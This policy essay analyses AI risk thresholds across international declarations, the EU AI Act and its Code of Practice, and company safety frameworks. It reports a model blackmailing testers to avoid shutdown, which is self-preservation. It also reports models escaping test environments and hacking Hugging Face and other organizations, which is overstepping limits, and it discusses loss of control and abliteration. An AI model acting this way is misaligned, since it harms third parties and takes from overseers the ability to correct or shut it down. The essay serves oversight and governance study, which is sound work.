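The main reason to take release decisions away from companies is that a company earns money from a release, while most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not its customers or shareholders. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that government, academia and civil society must determine and oversee the thresholds. The article cites the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic reported that the model had taken "extremely harmful actions" in tests, such as trying to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, and Anthropic alone decided that the model was fit for release. Competition is a further reason, because a developer with a strict threshold may lose business to one with a loose threshold unless the same rule binds both.

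Defenders of the Seoul arrangement could reply that in 2024 nobody knew enough to write the rule. The companies said their approaches might change because of the "evolving state of the science", and the ministers acknowledged that they needed more data on some risks. Even compute thresholds, the most convenient rule for a government to adopt, were in dispute. Cohere, one of the signatories, set out the doubts in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). A year later, respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) still disagreed about how to set different kinds of thresholds, and they mostly disagreed about what a company should do after crossing one.

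This reply is strong against a law that fixes test scores but much weaker against one that fixes how much harm is too much. Whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths is acceptable is a question about values, and virologists and programmers have no special authority to answer it. US aviation regulators set the limit and leave engineers to show that a design meets it. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan accept that AI risk management is young and conclude that it should borrow from nuclear energy and aviation rather than start afresh. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to enforce such a limit directly, but a government could set one and require companies to justify their capability thresholds against it. Scientific uncertainty is also no reason to prefer a company's judgment, since the company faces the same uncertainty.

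### International wording in 2026

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs. The 2026 edition sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists with their contents:

- malicious use, which covers crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
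- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and possible loss of control;
- systemic risks, which cover effects on the labor market and on human autonomy.

These categories are close to the headings the UK used before Bletchley, which were misuse, loss of control and societal harms. They sort risks by how the harm arises rather than by severity, so a chatbot's misleading answer and a model that escapes its developer's control both count as malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations and set no threshold. Their "systemic risks" also differ from those in the EU's AI Act, where the term covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models and can include a cyberattack.

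In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing and raising the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

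On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), emphasizes misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. This restores the cyber danger that the Seoul ministers had left out and adds nuclear and radiological weapons. The signatories also mention "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, which matters most for models with published weights.

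Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories set no common limits on risk, but committed to establishing a common framework for evaluation and risk management, two and a half years after the Seoul ministers had planned to identify shared thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

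The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and dropped Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. Google joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in a separate pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026) describes the pledge's aim as a human-centered approach to developing and using AI.

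## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Companies that break the EU's AI Act can be fined or lose access to a market of some 450 million people, whereas those that broke their commitments under the summit texts risked only their reputations. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, three weeks after the Seoul summit, and it covers AI systems ranging from job-screening software to chatbots. Its rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The Act defines a category of model, and a separate Code of Practice sets out which abilities could make such a model dangerous.

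### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The Act's category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which depends on two definitions. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Systemic risk, according to the full definition quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The value chain consists of the companies that build products on a model, so one flaw in the model could reach every hospital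 or bank whose software runs on it.

These two sentences leave most of the seven parts of a complete definition unspecified. They give no dangerous task, type of user or baseline, and unlike some US state laws, they don't measure harm in deaths or money. They define the level of ability only relative to the most advanced models. Suppose one of the best models of 2024 could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If the leading models of 2026 are far ahead of it, its capabilities are no longer high-impact under a literal reading, even though it can still guide the novice. Because Recital 111 assumes that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", the Act is better at identifying the most advanced models than the dangerous ones.

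### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because judging capabilities takes time, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 treats this figure as one of several approximations of capability. The count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment. For example, a developer that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run, 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning exceeds the threshold even though no single step does, because the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

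*Article 52* of the Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A company that has booked those chips for three months of training knows before it starts that it will pass that figure. The duty to notify can therefore begin before anyone has seen what the model can do, which addresses the timing problem that Anderljung and colleagues raised in 2023.

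A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument not well enough supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines tie the argument to the model's capabilities. The strongest case is therefore a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but still scores far below the leading models.

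A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not automatically exempt. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a small piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. It still performed close to the best models of its day, so a model like it could meet Article 51's first condition on its test results alone.

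### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that is less capable overall than the leading models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must weigh seven criteria, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Annex XIII*. The table applies them to an invented model that answers general questions, writes code, and also reads and designs DNA and protein sequences.

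| Criterion | Invented model | Case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 60 billion | Weak |
| Quality or size of training data | 11 trillion tokens, with an unusually good collection of virus genomes | Moderate |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Weak |
| Types of input and output | Text, code and biological sequences | Strong |
| Test results, autonomy and tools | Average on general tests; plans experiments and runs laboratory robots unaided | Strong |
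| Reach in the EU market | 12,000 registered business users | Strong; the Act presumes high impact from 10,000 |
| Registered end users | 300,000 | Weak |

Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria, so the Commission would have to justify designating the model. It could say that the model's biological capabilities equal or exceed those of the largest models, and that the model's reach gives it a comparable impact. The provider might reply that nearly all 12,000 businesses use it to translate invoices. If the Commission still designated the model, the provider could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

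The weak point is that someone at the Commission or on the Scientific Panel has to notice the model, because the provider has no compute figure to report and may sincerely believe that its model is ordinary. The model also has to be general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally means that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. If the provider sold only the sequence-design part, that part would probably not count as general-purpose.

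### The Code's list of dangers

The Code of Practice names the dangers that the Act's definitions leave out. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted its safety chapter over nine months, and their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the Code as voluntary. Providers that sign it have a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

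Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in its account of the Code. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines them as follows:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they can do.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
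- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first entry resembles an example in Executive Order 14110, but it refers to malicious actors, who may be trained chemists, rather than non-experts. It also counts help that makes an attack worse without making it easier. Neither text specifies what to compare the model's help with. The last entry restores a danger that the order's definition omitted.

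Besides these four risks, providers must look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. To help them, an appendix lists model capabilities and propensities that can create risk.

Some of the capabilities on the list are obviously dangerous, such as offensive cyber skills, help with acquiring weapons, deception, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. Others are features that companies advertise, including long-term planning, using software tools, learning new tasks, processing images and sound, and controlling physical machines. These features matter when combined with other capabilities. A model that can find a software flaw but can't use a computer can only report it, while one that can also plan and use tools might break into a server.

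The propensities include a model's conflict with human intentions or values, disregard for the law, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. They also include discriminatory bias, made-up facts, and unreliability. The appendix adds circumstances of use, such as how many people have access to the model and how easily someone could steal its weights or remove its safeguards.

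### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Each signatory must write a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the signatory must define tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must justify why meeting its criteria makes each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

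A company could apply this to cyber offence by testing its models on 100 simulated company networks (the numbers here are invented). A model that can take control of fewer than 20 networks without help is in tier 1, one that can take control of 20 to 59 is in tier 2, and one that can take control of 60 or more is in tier 3. The company considers its safeguards good enough for tier 2 but not for tier 3. Its new model takes control of 52 networks, which would put it in tier 2, but the Code also requires a safety margin for the limits of the tests and safeguards. If past models improved by about 10 networks once outsiders found better ways to prompt them, the company should plan for 62 and treat the model as tier 3.

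A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. This closely follows the Seoul procedure for intolerable risk and has the same gap, because a second company could set the boundary of tier 3 at 85 networks. The Code is stricter because the company must submit its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, so an official will at least see the number and the reasons for it.

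The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, shows how far companies are free to set their own terms. It is built around the four specified risks and describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm". This phrase is easier to apply than the Act's definition, but it leaves the developer to interpret "large-scale".

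### Public security and national security

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Act follows that division. Article 2, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The Act exempts military systems, but its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security. These provisions are compatible because the exemption concerns who uses a system and for what, while the definition concerns the danger that a model on the open market presents to the public. Suppose a provider sells a model to businesses across Europe, and the French defense ministry orders a version for its own cyber unit. The ministry's system falls outside the Act, but the commercial model is still covered,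 and the provider must assess whether criminals could use it for the kind of attack that the cyber unit practices.

The US order was a national-security measure from the start, and an intelligence agency was among the testers. The Commission has no intelligence service and no authority over European armies, so it treats the same cyber capability as a matter of product safety. National governments hold the best evidence about nuclear weapons or state hacking, and it is classified. The Code's definition of CBRN risk does not give providers access to that evidence.

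### Duties and powers since August 2026

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*): they must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The Code adds deadlines for first reports, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

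*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes what the Commission can now enforce. Its examples of large-scale harm are the Code's four risks plus threats to fundamental rights. The Commission also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, which may be useful because the rules depend heavily on what companies disclose.

Under Articles 91 to 93 (text from the Emerging Technology Observatory, ETO), the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

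Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The threat of fines could speed up access to models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic let the EU see its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests that the Commission could not yet enforce.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

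The first serious cases occurred before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Commission officials were in talks with both companies by July 31, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

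On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said of the requests in October that they concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security requests included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

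*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

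### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Both companies have a serious legal defense, because the incidents happened during testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. The exemption spares universities and start-ups from having every experiment regulated. It also rests on the assumption that a product still in the laboratory can't hurt anyone outside it, which was reasonable for most software.

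*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both sets of remarks and the Commission's comparison with a virus escaping from a laboratory.

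The comparison explains why someone ought to regulate such an escape, but it doesn't show that the Act does. Article 2 withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. This doesn't help the Commission, because neither company intended to test its agents on Hugging Face or anyone else.

A safer argument would rely on the model's release, because the Commission would not have to treat an accident as a product launch. A company that sells a model in the EU must have assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks, and an escape during testing is strong evidence of how well it did so. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An argument based on release would not apply to a company that keeps a dangerous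 model for its own staff and never sells it.

The Code's signatories promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary promise can't widen the scope of the Act. Virkkunen has maintained that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She has a good case for models on the market, but her claim about unreleased ones depends on a reading of Article 2 that no court has yet tested.

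### Too broad, or too vague?

The complaint about breadth mainly concerns the compute threshold. At least 33 models had crossed it by mid-2025, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has forecast that between 103 and 306 will have done so by the end of 2028. Most of them will be well behind the leaders by then, yet the law will presume that each matches "the most advanced" unless its provider proves otherwise. In the same forecast, a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

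The European Commission replies in its questions and answers on the Act that it can raise the threshold, or add others, so that the rules keep singling out the most advanced models. Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary. In late July 2026 the threshold in the official text was still 10^25. Raising it would ease the burden on companies with large but mediocre models, and the Commission could still designate any efficient, dangerous models that fell below the new threshold. The Code already eases the burden by letting a provider skip outside evaluators for a model that it can show is at least as safe as one it has assessed. On balance the critics are right that the number is out of date, but the Commission can correct it without a new law.

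The Code only partly addresses the complaint that the Act is vague. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) includes the heading "Unclear terms, undefined risks", though the law firm wrote it before the Code appeared and aimed it largely at other parts of the Act. The Code has since named and described four risks, but it has not said how much risk is too much. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

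Defenders of the Code can answer that fixed scores would be obsolete within months, and that measurable tiers give the AI Office something specific to challenge. The Office has shown that it will reject sparse documentation. But to fine a company for setting tier 3 at 85 networks instead of 60, it would have to persuade a court that Article 55 required the lower number, even though neither the Act nor the Code specifies a number.

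## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments both leave developers to decide how capable a model must be before it needs special safeguards. Developers record these decisions in their safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

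The three companies with the most capable models revise their frameworks at very different rates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using this version in September 2026 to rate GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, though it had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April 17, 2026.

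OpenAI has two levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical covers those that create a new kind of danger. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and added lower Tracked Capability Levels in 2026. Anthropic lists its thresholds in a table without ranking them.

### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Baseline |
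|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new one without human help | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | None stated |
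| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon whose effects could match those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked | The same actors | Carry out attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

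Where the companies state a baseline, it lies in the past, which avoids risk creep.

Google DeepMind's threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI researches the risks from these weapons but sets no threshold for them, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. Anthropic's 2025 policy covered them, but the table in its current policy does not.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by "additional expected harm", so its evaluators have to consider how many people might attempt an attack as well as what the model can do. Suppose a model raises an attacker's yearly chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The model then adds 500 expected deaths a year if there are 50 would-be attackers, but only 50 if there are five. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions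 of dollars in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" harm.

### Cyber operations

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. To reach Critical, it must develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI doesn't specify who is using the model at either level, because the model carries out most of the attack itself.

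A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold doesn't specify a task, so evaluators have much more room for judgment than under OpenAI's wording.

Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR reported in December 2025 that an earlier version covered cyber operations. The policy addresses only the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most cyberattacks would fall well short of that. One row covers AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, but no row covers a customer who uses a model to shut down a regional power grid. This gap is serious given that Anthropic's own models attacked three organizations during testing.

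### Automated AI research

Each company measures automated research against its own staff or its own past progress. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving each of the company's researchers a very capable "mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

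Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much AI help. This doubling must plausibly result from automation and happen in a way that suggests further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If more compute and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling that progress would make it 81 times more effective.

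Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that has already made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. AI that tripled a company's rate of progress might cross Anthropic's threshold and the first of Google DeepMind's, but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase.

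Outsiders would struggle to check any of these results because they depend on internal staffing, costs and unreleased models. Google DeepMind defends using its own experience as evidence by arguing that no other group is likely to work much harder than Google at automating AI research. That is a reasonable way to measure the capability, but it means the evidence comes mainly from the company itself.

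### Safeguards before release and during development

The frameworks attach some safeguards to release and others to development or internal use.

| Threshold reached | Before release | During development or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Protection against misuse in biology and cyber | Security controls; for cyber, also protection against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use |
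| OpenAI, Critical | Protection that meets a Critical standard | The same; development halts until OpenAI has specified that standard |
| Anthropic, biology | Filters that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, and continuing tests of both | Security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, automated research | Systematic alignment assessments and tests of the filters | Logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats |
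| Google DeepMind, misuse | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and internal approval | Security of the model weights |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | A safety case and internal approval | Stronger security; a safety case before high-risk internal use |

OpenAI's Critical rule is the strictest as written. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that the company had not yet determined what safeguards a Critical model would need. Halting development until it did was a safe default, but it meant OpenAI would have to write the standard under pressure, while a valuable model was on hold.

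If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind allows further development without added safeguards against misuse, as long as security is adequate. The company can judge security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the company concludes that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The companies define capabilities against fixed baselines but let competitors' conduct influence how they respond. Google DeepMind may count a release as adding little risk if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by citing the risk that other companies' models already pose, although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve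 the risk report. Risk creep can therefore return when a company decides whether to release a model.

### Why "cannot rule out" often counts as reached

Companies have usually adopted biological safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the capability level requiring them. Two months later, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

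The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below the thresholds, the safeguards applied.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability gets harder as models improve. No company can ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so evaluators use substitutes such as expert-level questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory procedures. A model that fails basic virology questions almost certainly cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but a model that answers them all might still leave out practical knowledge the novice needs. High scores therefore don't prove that a model is dangerous, but they mean the company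 can no longer use these tests as evidence that it is safe. More realistic tests take months, and by then the company may have released a better model.

Adding safeguards too late is also worse than adding them too early. A delay could lead to deaths, and the company cannot recall advice the model has already given. Adding them too early costs the company money and leads it to refuse some legitimate biologists. Precaution is the better policy here, provided that officials don't read "treated as High" as a finding that the model can do what the threshold describes.

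The same reasoning has spread beyond biology. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth applies when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the phrase "cannot rule out" for Astra on August 7, and the company gave a definite rating less than a month later. Cyber evaluators can test a model on real software in an isolated network, but biologists have no equally quick and safe way to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability.

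### What the uplift trials found

Human uplift trials come closest to testing the biological thresholds directly. In the trial Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a model without its usual safeguards. Experts gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about ten people, and the trial measured only planning.

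*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

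*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 participants. From June to August 2025, researchers randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together represented a multistage procedure. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the procedure, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which worked without AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that using the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success, so even this large trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

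The frameworks do not explain how to turn test results into a decision. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's to models that "significantly help". Neither specifies whether 1.4 times the success rate would be enough, or whether four times the accuracy on written problems would count at all.

### What twelve frameworks share

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve company safety frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, without which a company can easily underestimate what its model can do. The dangers covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

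*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published the same month, assessed the quality of the commitments as well as their presence. The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35% across its 65 criteria. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified the capability at which they would pause development. This finding is compatible with the eight halting conditions METR counted, because a company can promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate without specifying what would make them inadequate.

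A few thresholds are numerical. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling both concern AI research, where a company can measure its own output. Companies have no comparable data on how often terrorists succeed. A company could still publish how much uplift in a specified trial it would consider too much, even if the link between that result and real attacks remained uncertain.

### Thresholds that companies loosened or dropped

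| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own triggered stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion had its own Critical threshold | OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Autonomous replication was part of a tracked danger | It is a research topic with no High or Critical level |
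| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did | It separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Misalignment had its own exploratory Critical level | It has a lower, Tracked level |

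OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. The old Critical threshold for persuasion described content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society must provide much of the response to persuasion but objected that this did not excuse OpenAI. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory.

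OpenAI also changed its release rule. According to Fortune, it had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". It now allows the release of models rated High if they have sufficient safeguards. This weakens the rule less than it appears to, because the old score already took safeguards into account, while the new levels describe what a model could do without them.

Anthropic's change of February 2026 went further. The company argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only when it clearly has the lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The most likely race is a close one with at least one careless competitor, and in that case Anthropic promises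 only to "strongly consider" a pause. Every company in such a race could make the same argument, in which case none would pause.

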